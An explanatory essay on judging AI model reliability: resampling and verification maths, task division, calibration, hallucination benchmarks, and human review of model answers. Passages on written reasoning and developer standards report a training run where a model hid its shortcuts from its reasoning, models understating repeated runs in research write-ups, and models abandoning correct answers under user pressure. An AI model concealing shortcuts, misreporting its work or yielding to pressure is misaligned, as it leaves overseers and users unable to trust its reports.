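When asking is quick and cheap, the person can ask again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. There is about an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, but the person still has to work out which one.

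Suppose a model gets 10% of its attempts right, and a check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, the check accepts all 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't raise this share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportions.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after *n* attempts. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, the formula is

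(*a*/*s*)[1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ].

Here *a* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.145, so 20 attempts give the user a right answer 66% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time and nothing 4% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise the chance of a right answer only to 69%. If the check passed 1% of wrong answers instead of 5%, 92% of the accepted answers would be right, so improving the check would help far more than allowing more attempts.

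Attempts by one model are not independent, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge each time. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved a set of mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If its tries had been independent, ten would have solved 96% of the problems, but they solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Another small model, Gemma-7B, tended to fail on the same problems. Models that check answers can also share weaknesses. On a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight models acting as judges. Current models solve far more of these problems, but they still have gaps in their knowledge.

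Suppose, as a simplified case, that the model solves each problem in one half of the set on 20% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is now only 49%. With the check that passes 5% of wrong answers, an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 69% of the time. If the check has already rejected nine attempts, the model probably can't solve the problem, and an answer accepted on the tenth is right only 33% of the time. By the twentieth attempt, this falls to about 5%.

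This explains a result that Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write short programs until one passed a set of tests, then used more thorough tests to find faulty programs that had passed. Once they counted the harm from faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated the attempts as free. When a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero. A proof checker such as Lean is an exception because it does not pass wrong proofs, so more attempts can only help. With any weaker check, it makes sense to limit the number of attempts in advance and, once the limit is reached, change something, such as by adding missing information or asking for a smaller part.

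Taking the most common answer is a poor substitute for checking answers when the model is usually wrong. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, sampling more answers makes that wrong answer more likely to win the vote. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study, the share of mathematics problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. Majority voting and automatic scoring stopped improving at around 100 attempts, so they failed to select most of the additional right answers.

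### Chains of steps

A chain of steps succeeds only if every step does, whereas one success is enough with repeated attempts. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain succeeds 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. If one misunderstanding tends to cause errors in several steps, the same number of errors falls in fewer chains, so more than 60% of chains succeed.

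Checking after each step makes the whole chain considerably more likely to succeed. If the checks catch 80% of errors and the person repairs them correctly, each step's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the chain succeeds 90% of the time.

A single check at the end may catch errors just as well, but repairs take longer. Suppose each of ten steps takes a person an hour, and a final check catches 80% of faulty results without showing which step went wrong. The person has to redo all ten steps about 32% of the time, which adds 3.2 hours on average. With a check after every step, they redo 0.4 steps on average, which adds 24 minutes. Errors go undetected about as often either way, 8% of the time with the final check and 10% with separate checks. The nine extra checks are therefore worthwhile if each takes less than about 19 minutes.

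A model is rarely equally reliable at every step of a task. If it succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine steps and 60% of the time on a tenth, it gets all ten right 55% of the time. Adding a check that fixes 80% of errors to the weak step raises this to 84%, while adding it to one of the strong steps raises it by less than half a percentage point. The person could also do the weak step themselves and leave the other nine to the model.

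### Where to divide a task

Part of a task is suitable for a model if the person can state it fully, check it separately and put the result back without losing context. Suppose a museum wants to turn 400 handwritten cards into an online catalogue. Transcribing the cards is suitable because the instructions fit in a paragraph, someone can compare each transcript with a photograph of the card, and the card's number shows where the transcript belongs. Choosing which objects deserve a long entry is less suitable because it depends on the curator's plans for the collection, and explaining those may take longer than making the choice.

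Even the transcription can suffer from missing context. If the model sees one card at a time, the same maker may end up in the catalogue twice, as "J. Hartmann" and "Johann Hartmann", although both transcripts are accurate. Checking each transcript against its card won't reveal this. The curator can give the model a list of known makers along with each card, but somebody should also check the names across the finished catalogue.

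Another sensible place to divide a task is just before any action that is hard to undo. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer could still reject the fix before it affected anyone.

### When dividing the task fails

Xu and colleagues tested letting a model choose how to divide a task. When GPT-5-mini had low confidence on a question, they had it split the question into subtasks, about nine on average. The model answered the subtasks and rated its confidence in each answer. People recruited online then had to answer any subtask on which its confidence was below 0.8, and could override its other answers. Finally, the model combined the subtask answers into one answer to the original question.

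The table compares this with the model alone and with people who answered the whole question unaided. The figures for people are majority answers.

| Task | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Reading long documents | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
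| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

Dividing the work between people and the model did better than either alone on fact search and the exam questions. The fact-search questions required several separate facts, which people could look up one by one. The exam result was two right answers out of eleven, both on specialised topics where the subtasks gave people something to search for. On long documents, dividing the work did much better than people alone but no better than the model alone. The model sent almost none of those subtasks to people.

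The divided method got every deception question wrong. Participants had to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, a tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, none of which covered whether the tutor was suspicious. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model divided up the topic of the conversation and left out the question participants had to answer. They suggest telling the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour in each part of the conversation. When framing the question is the hard part, a person should do it before anyone divides the work.

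Splitting up the science questions failed for a different reason. Many required considering several constraints together, such as a molecule's symmetry and its measured spectrum. On some, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked for no help and got the final answer wrong. It had no way to notice that one answer was false when it combined them. On some logic puzzles, it translated each person's statement into formal logic but left out the actual puzzle, which was to work out which statements could be true together.

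These are small samples from a small model, and the participants were not experts. Experts might have succeeded on some of the science questions, but they would also have trouble with parts that interact. Dividing a task more finely makes each part easier to check, but it also makes the parts harder to combine because more pairs of them could conflict. Five parts have ten such pairs, and ten parts have 45.

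Joining the parts can also take more time than the model saves. Suppose somebody splits a four-hour report into eight equal parts and gives six to a model, which saves three hours of writing. Explaining each of the six to the model and checking the result takes 15 minutes, or 90 minutes in total. If removing repetition and reconciling figures takes another 100 minutes, the person has spent ten minutes more than they saved.

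## Reading the model's stated confidence and other signs of error

Few users check everything a model gives them, so it helps to know which answers are most likely to be wrong. Useful signs include the model's stated confidence, whether it gives the same answer twice, and whether it cites a source. These signs are weaker evidence than a proper check, but most take only seconds to read.

### Calibration and abstention

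A model's stated confidence, like the scores discussed earlier, is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. The table gives invented results for two models that each gave 100 answers at each level of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Right answers, calibrated model | Right answers, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 45 |
| 70% | 70 | 55 |
| 90% | 90 | 65 |

Someone who takes the overconfident model's 90% literally will expect ten wrong answers in a hundred and get 35. The percentages are still useful to anyone who has seen the table, because they can read "90%" as 65% and know that those answers are more likely to be right than the ones marked 50%.

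A user can detect overconfidence this severe by keeping a short record of the model's stated percentages and which answers turned out to be right. Out of 20 answers given at 90% confidence, a calibrated model would get five or more wrong only about 4% of the time, while the overconfident model would do so 88% of the time.

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. A calibrated model can abstain sensibly by declining whenever its confidence is too low for the answer's intended use.

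A confidence percentage in a chatbot's answer is generated text, like the rest of the answer. The model also computes a probability for each possible next word, which users rarely see. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of these probabilities for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but less so in the version chatbot users get, which has also been through reinforcement learning.

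### Why models guess

During pretraining, a model sees a huge amount of text with no labels showing which statements are true. It can still learn spelling, because spelling follows patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts this with trying to learn pets' birthdays from their photographs. However good the program is, it will make mistakes, because the photographs don't show the birthdays.

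Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to reproduce text will make errors of this kind even if all the text is true. Their proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Half the statements are true, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half are drawn at random from *N* plausible false ones. A statement is classified as true if the model would write it with a probability above 1/*N*.

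Each false statement makes up 1/(2*N*) of the test. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the model must write it with more than twice that probability. Wrongly rejecting true statements also leads to errors. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements as much probability in total as they have in the training text, and when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, nearly all of this probability goes to false ones. The result is

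error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*N* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of true statements and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays *V*/*N* is tiny, since every person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Nobody can judge a birthday that never appeared in the text, so the model will write wrong ones.

The proof also gives a rough estimate of how often a model will make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Many pages mention Einstein's birthday, so models seldom get it wrong.

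Later training could remove these errors, since a model can learn to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. They argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer, so a model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and a model that says "I don't know" has no chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

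OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Share of given answers that were right | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, although three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

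Kalai and colleagues propose a larger deduction, which the test would announce in the question. The model would be asked to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%.

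The best threshold for a user depends on the alternative and on how much harm a mistake would do. By the decision rule, an unchecked answer is better than doing the work oneself when *p* is above *q* − (*w* − *c*)/*L*. For the accountant's spreadsheet formula, that threshold is about 84% in the client's report and 31% in the rough plan. A model that abstained whenever it was less than 84% sure would suit the report but would withhold many guesses that would be useful in the plan. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold partly because no single threshold suits everyone.

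A user can tell a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, but the model may answer anyway. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

### What a hallucination rate measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty of this kind to 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no search engine and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly right, and "28.0" is wrong. In the net score, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

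Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current version of the benchmark on both accuracy and net score, got 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong. Leaving partly right answers aside, it answered about 91 questions in 100, and 79 of those 91 answers, or 87%, were right. A reader deciding whether to rely on one of its answers needs the 87% figure, which the benchmark's main results don't include.

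The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partly right or not at all. Fable 5.2 failed to get about 21 questions in 100 right and answered 12 of those wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, even though most of its answers are right.

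Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%. If its accuracy were 50%, for example, it would give two wrong answers per hundred questions, and 96% of the answers it gave would be right. As long as its accuracy is above about 21%, the answers it gives are right more often than Fable 5.2's. Fable 5.2 may well have broader knowledge, but it is also more likely to answer questions outside that knowledge.

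The published results from 2025 allow a fuller comparison. The table combines the figures from Jackson and colleagues with others that follow from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of ventured answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31 | 54% |
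| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 42% |

GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, but the answers it gave were less likely to be right, because it more often guessed when it could have declined to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, yet its answers were the least likely to be right, because it could answer so few questions correctly. Anyone choosing a model for factual questions therefore needs to know both its accuracy and its hallucination rate.

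A very small model can have a low hallucination rate just by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current benchmark, at 8%. OpenAI explains that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge whether that is enough to answer.

The hallucination rate matters more as questions get harder. Suppose a historian asks a model only questions that an ordinary search failed to answer, and the model can answer 30% of them correctly. With a rate of 57%, it would give about 40 wrong answers for every 30 right ones, so only 43% of its answers would be right. With a rate of 4%, about 91% would be right. The historian could put each question to a model with a low hallucination rate first, and treat any answer that only a model with a higher rate gives as a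 lead to check.

None of this shows whether Fable 5.2 is calibrated. If it was 87% sure of its answers on average, its confidence matched its accuracy, but the benchmark doesn't collect confidence percentages.

### Signs in the question

Some questions call for caution even before the model answers. The proof by Kalai and colleagues suggests being careful with facts that few pages mention, such as the title of an obscure dissertation. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found other kinds of risky question by asking leading chatbots the same things every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

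Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Someone asking about a benefit or a legal right should include the date and the place in the question, then check that the answer mentions both.

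The language of the question also affects a model's accuracy. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali and 78.3% in Swahili. The models were thus wrong nearly twice as often in Swahili as in English.

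Questions that required judgment were harder still. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but only 71% to 77% when deciding whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The models averaged 33.8%, about the same as guessing, when asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. So a good answer to a factual question is little reason to trust the same model's opinion on policy.

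### Agreement between answers

A user can ask the same question several times in separate conversations, so that the model doesn't see its earlier answers. If the answers differ, at most one is right. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai were an obvious sign of guessing.

Agreement among repeated answers is better evidence when a question has many possible answers than when it is yes-or-no. Suppose a model is asked for 100 dates. It has learned the right date for 80 and a wrong date for five, and it guesses the other 15. Asked three times, it will repeat the 85 dates it has learned, but its guesses will almost always differ. Repetition therefore reveals 15 of the 20 errors, and 80 of the 85 consistent answers (94%) are right. It reveals fewer errors on yes-or-no questions, because three random guesses agree a quarter of the time.

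Repeating a question does not correct a mistake the model has learned. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials, but the correct answer is one. A user who asked twice and got "two" both times would have gained false confidence. A model can also give the same outdated answer every time.

Full Fact questioned chatbots daily and found a few clear inconsistencies, including a chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer. Answers can also change because new information becomes available. Full Fact separately asked chatbots about false stories before and after publishing its own articles debunking them. After publication, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-checks to correctly identify some images of Earth as AI-generated, while two other Gemini models still got it wrong. When an answer changes from one week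 to the next, it is worth checking the sources, since either version could be right.

Asking different models works in much the same way. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three chatbots gave three different titles, years and universities, and none got the title or year right. Agreement between models is more reassuring than agreement among one model's repeated answers, but it is less reassuring than it seems because models often share misconceptions.

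Agreement can also strengthen a warning. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a four-arm test in which a verifier flagged suspected errors and experts reviewed them. Of the 55 items flagged in all four arms, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of the 50 flagged in only one. Even a repeated warning was therefore only slightly more likely than not to point to a real hallucination, and the verifier was mistaken on 75 of the 160 items overall.

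### Contradictions and cited sources

If an answer contradicts itself, something in it must be false. A model might write that a treaty came into force in 1994 and, two paragraphs later, that it lapsed in 1992. A reader can see the problem without knowing anything about the treaty, but still has to find out which date is wrong. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since a single false date may not conflict with anything else in it.

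A cited source is little evidence for an answer until the reader opens it, and even then the source itself may be false. In one test by the charity Full Fact, a chatbot supported a false story about Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, with links to fake news articles of the kind the charity often debunks. The links worked, and the articles agreed with the chatbot.

A real source may also not support the claim it is cited for. Al Jazeera's *AI models misrepresent news events nearly half the time, study says* (2025) reports that 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news had significant sourcing problems, such as claims that the cited source did not support. The assistants have changed since, so this figure is only a rough guide to current ones.

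In the cardiology audit, wrong numerical thresholds were the most common kind of true hallucination, at 42% of cases. Another 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10% were invented attributions. A doctor who checked only that the cited guideline exists would therefore have missed most of these errors, but comparing the numbers with the guideline would have caught many of them.

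### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users all or part of it. Working step by step can make the answer more accurate. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and correctly counted one D. A reader can check those steps.

The reasoning is less useful for finding out what a model actually did, because it can leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the penalty had worked.

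Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result shows that training can remove the mention of a shortcut more easily than the shortcut itself. It comes from a training accident, so it doesn't show how often released models hide shortcuts. Readers should take seriously any shortcut the reasoning mentions, but they still have to check the work when it mentions none. With code, for example, they can look for special cases that exist only to make the tests pass.

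### Challenging the answer

Disagreeing with a model or asking whether it is sure is a common but unreliable way to test an answer, because the model may abandon a correct one. In the UNESCO study, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Every model gave up some of its correct answers, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

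*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with correct answers. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence.

Challenging a model's answer can reveal very little about whether it is right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and when the user objects, it abandons a third of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It then changes 36 answers, 30 of which were right, so an answer it abandons is still about 83% likely to have been correct. Of the 64 answers it keeps, 60 are right, or 94%. Both figures are close to the 90% reliability the user started with.

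The danger is greatest for people who already believe something false, because they will object to a correct answer. If someone who thinks carbon dioxide has little effect on the climate disputes a correct explanation, the model may end up agreeing with them.

A safer way to test an answer is to ask the question again in a new conversation, without revealing the earlier answer or the user's view. The user can also give the model specific evidence, such as a page from the relevant regulation, and ask what follows from it. If the model then changes its answer, the user can check whether the evidence supports the change.

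### How readers respond to these signs

Even good signs help only if readers interpret them correctly. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested three signs in an experiment with 308 people (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

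So explanations increased reliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources and inconsistencies were more useful because they made people warier of wrong answers in particular. Adding an explanation to every answer may make a product more persuasive without improving users' decisions.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. When readers saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' did. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

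The researchers then had the models word their explanations to match their internal confidence scores, for instance by sounding unsure when the score was low, and both gaps narrowed. The scores evidently contained useful information about reliability that the models' usual wording did not convey. Ordinary chatbot users can't easily repeat this because they don't see the scores. They can ask for a short answer with a confidence percentage, and compare the percentages with a record of which answers turned out to be right.

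Better wording of a model's confidence helps only if that confidence is informative. If a model writes "90%" beside answers that are right 65% of the time, readers who trust the number may skip checks they would otherwise have made.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated, which means acknowledging uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also asks Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include being honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made.

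The constitution accepts that people will rely on Claude for things they can't check themselves, as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. It says this is appropriate only if the source is reliable and people's trust is sensitive to that reliability.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI summarises its rule on uncertainty as saying that it is better to indicate doubt or ask for clarification than to confidently give information that may be wrong. The versions published in 2025 ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A benchmark that counts only right answers gives the last three the same score, so a developer who trains for high scores on it works against this ranking.

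Models have become much better at admitting when they don't know an answer, though unevenly. In 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave more right answers than wrong ones, despite instructions to answer only if confident. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for each wrong one, on a version of the test without the easiest questions. But it still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

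The evidence is less encouraging on whether models admit what they did not do. Owen and Bye found that models writing up research played down or left out repeated runs that had made their methods look better, and in Google's training run the model concealed a larger share of its shortcuts. Both cases involved long technical tasks, where an omission is harder to notice than a wrong date.

When a model gives way under pressure, it also becomes harder for users to match their trust to its reliability. If a user disputes a correct answer and the model agrees with them, its answer has become worse, but the user will probably trust the model more.

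## Deciding whether a person should have the last word

When a person and a model disagree, most organisations let the person decide whose answer to use. This makes results worse if the person rejects too many correct answers from the model, though it seems safe because the person can always accept the model's answer.

### What the person has to add

Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "human augmentation" for the weaker result that a person does better with the model than without it. Human augmentation is enough to justify using the model where a person has to decide anyway, but it doesn't justify involving the person, because the model might do better still on its own.

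An office tested a model against its clerk on 60 insurance claims. The model got 55 right and the clerk 51, and the clerk was right on only two of the model's five errors. If the clerk had the last word and always knew which answer was right, the total would rise to 57, but always choosing their own answer would lower it to 51. If the clerk corrected both errors but also overruled two of the model's right answers, the total would be 55, the same as the model's score without review.

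In general, suppose the model is right with probability *p*. The person replaces a share *r* of its wrong answers with right ones, and a share *s* of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they are right with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*.

If a model is right with probability *p*, and a person reviewing its answers corrects a wrong one with probability *r* and spoils a right one with probability *s*, the review raises accuracy only if *r*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). When the model is right half the time, the person only has to be more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. When it is right 90% of the time, they have to be more than nine times as likely, and at 98%, more than 49 times. A reviewer who improved the answers of last year's model may therefore make those of a more accurate model worse, even if *r* and *s* stay the same.

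### Experiments with older systems

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference by Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People and AI together, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
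| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, did better alone than both did together. The gain for creating content could be due to chance, though the difference between creating and choosing was statistically significant.

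Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, people looked for fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In the other, people identified birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures.

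Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation is that people give their own answers too much weight regardless of who is better, which does little harm when they are better than the AI but a lot when they are worse. The two explanations call for different remedies, because people who overweight their own answers would improve just by deferring to the AI more often.

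Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that participants had no chance to learn how to use them. The typical study gave people about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback.

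In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone when they got explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31), and better when they got both (*g* = +0.30), though the second estimate rests on 24 comparisons and its range includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so some other difference between the studies may explain the result. Still, feedback is easy to give wherever the right answer eventually becomes known, and reviewers can hardly improve if they never learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

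Most of these experiments predate widespread use of chatbots. More than 95% of them gave the person the final decision, so they provide little evidence about other arrangements. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an automated system that adds new studies to the evidence as they appear.

### Sending the doubtful questions to people

If people can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong, the model's own confidence may help identify them. Xu and colleagues, whose experiment on dividing up tasks was described earlier, also tested a simpler rule that used the model's answer when its confidence was high enough and the majority answer from a group of people otherwise. They compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on 1,886 questions covering general knowledge, long documents, reasoning and deception.

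On the 952 questions used for the final comparison, people were right 49.9% of the time, the model 68.9% and the combination 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish the combination's 0.4-point gain over the model from luck. There was also little to gain, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%, and the combination achieved about a twentieth of that improvement.

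One reason is that the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. Better confidence scores would not have been enough, because low confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for everyone. On the 122 test questions where the model's confidence was lowest, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%. A useful rule has to find the questions that a person is more likely than the model to get right, and low confidence alone doesn't identify them.

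Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose to 38.3%, slightly above the model's. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. The rise on questions it had got wrong was 5.3 points, which could be chance. People had mostly learned to agree with the model. They also tended to favour the first of the two answers even when the second was right.

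The type of question may be a better guide than confidence to whether a person should have the last word. In one set of deception questions, people were good at noticing social manipulation and the model was good at noticing technical threats. An organisation that knew this could send each type of question to whichever handled it better. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini would leave fewer errors to correct, but experts could correct more of them than members of the public could.

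Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, explain why it matters so much that people and models make different mistakes. Someone who knows exactly how reliable a model is can benefit from any information it adds, but without that knowledge the benefit is guaranteed only under stricter conditions. If the person and the model tend to err in opposite directions, giving the model's forecast a little weight is guaranteed to help, provided the forecast has some minimum connection with the truth. The guarantee holds for errors in the same direction only when the model is good enough, or the person bad enough, to make up for the overlap.

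Byun and Wilder found that people and models erred in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who combines an AI's evidence with their own. If both have seen the same clues, a person who ignores the overlap counts those clues twice. As a result, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. By this analysis, GPT-4o does better alone than with a person. But in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Whether a person improves a given model's results evidently depends on the questions, the people or the method of analysis, so it makes sense to test the person and the model together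 on the actual job, just as one would test the model alone.

### Doctors, models and both together

Many medical comparisons test doctors and models only separately. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. According to Fortune (2026), the model was o1-preview, and the doctors who marked the diagnoses didn't know which came from the model. This is evidence that the model was better, but researchers also have to test doctors and the model together to find out whether a doctor should review its diagnoses.

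Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested AI-assisted diagnosis with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. The doctors read complex written cases and listed up to three diagnoses for each. Half worked without AI. The rest answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

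In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work through cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with theirs. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an earlier trial that simply gave doctors access to GPT-4. *RareLens* (2026) presents a system for rare diseases and counts a case as a success only if every stage was right.

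| Trial | Doctors alone | Together | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| GPT-4 trial in Sánchez | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

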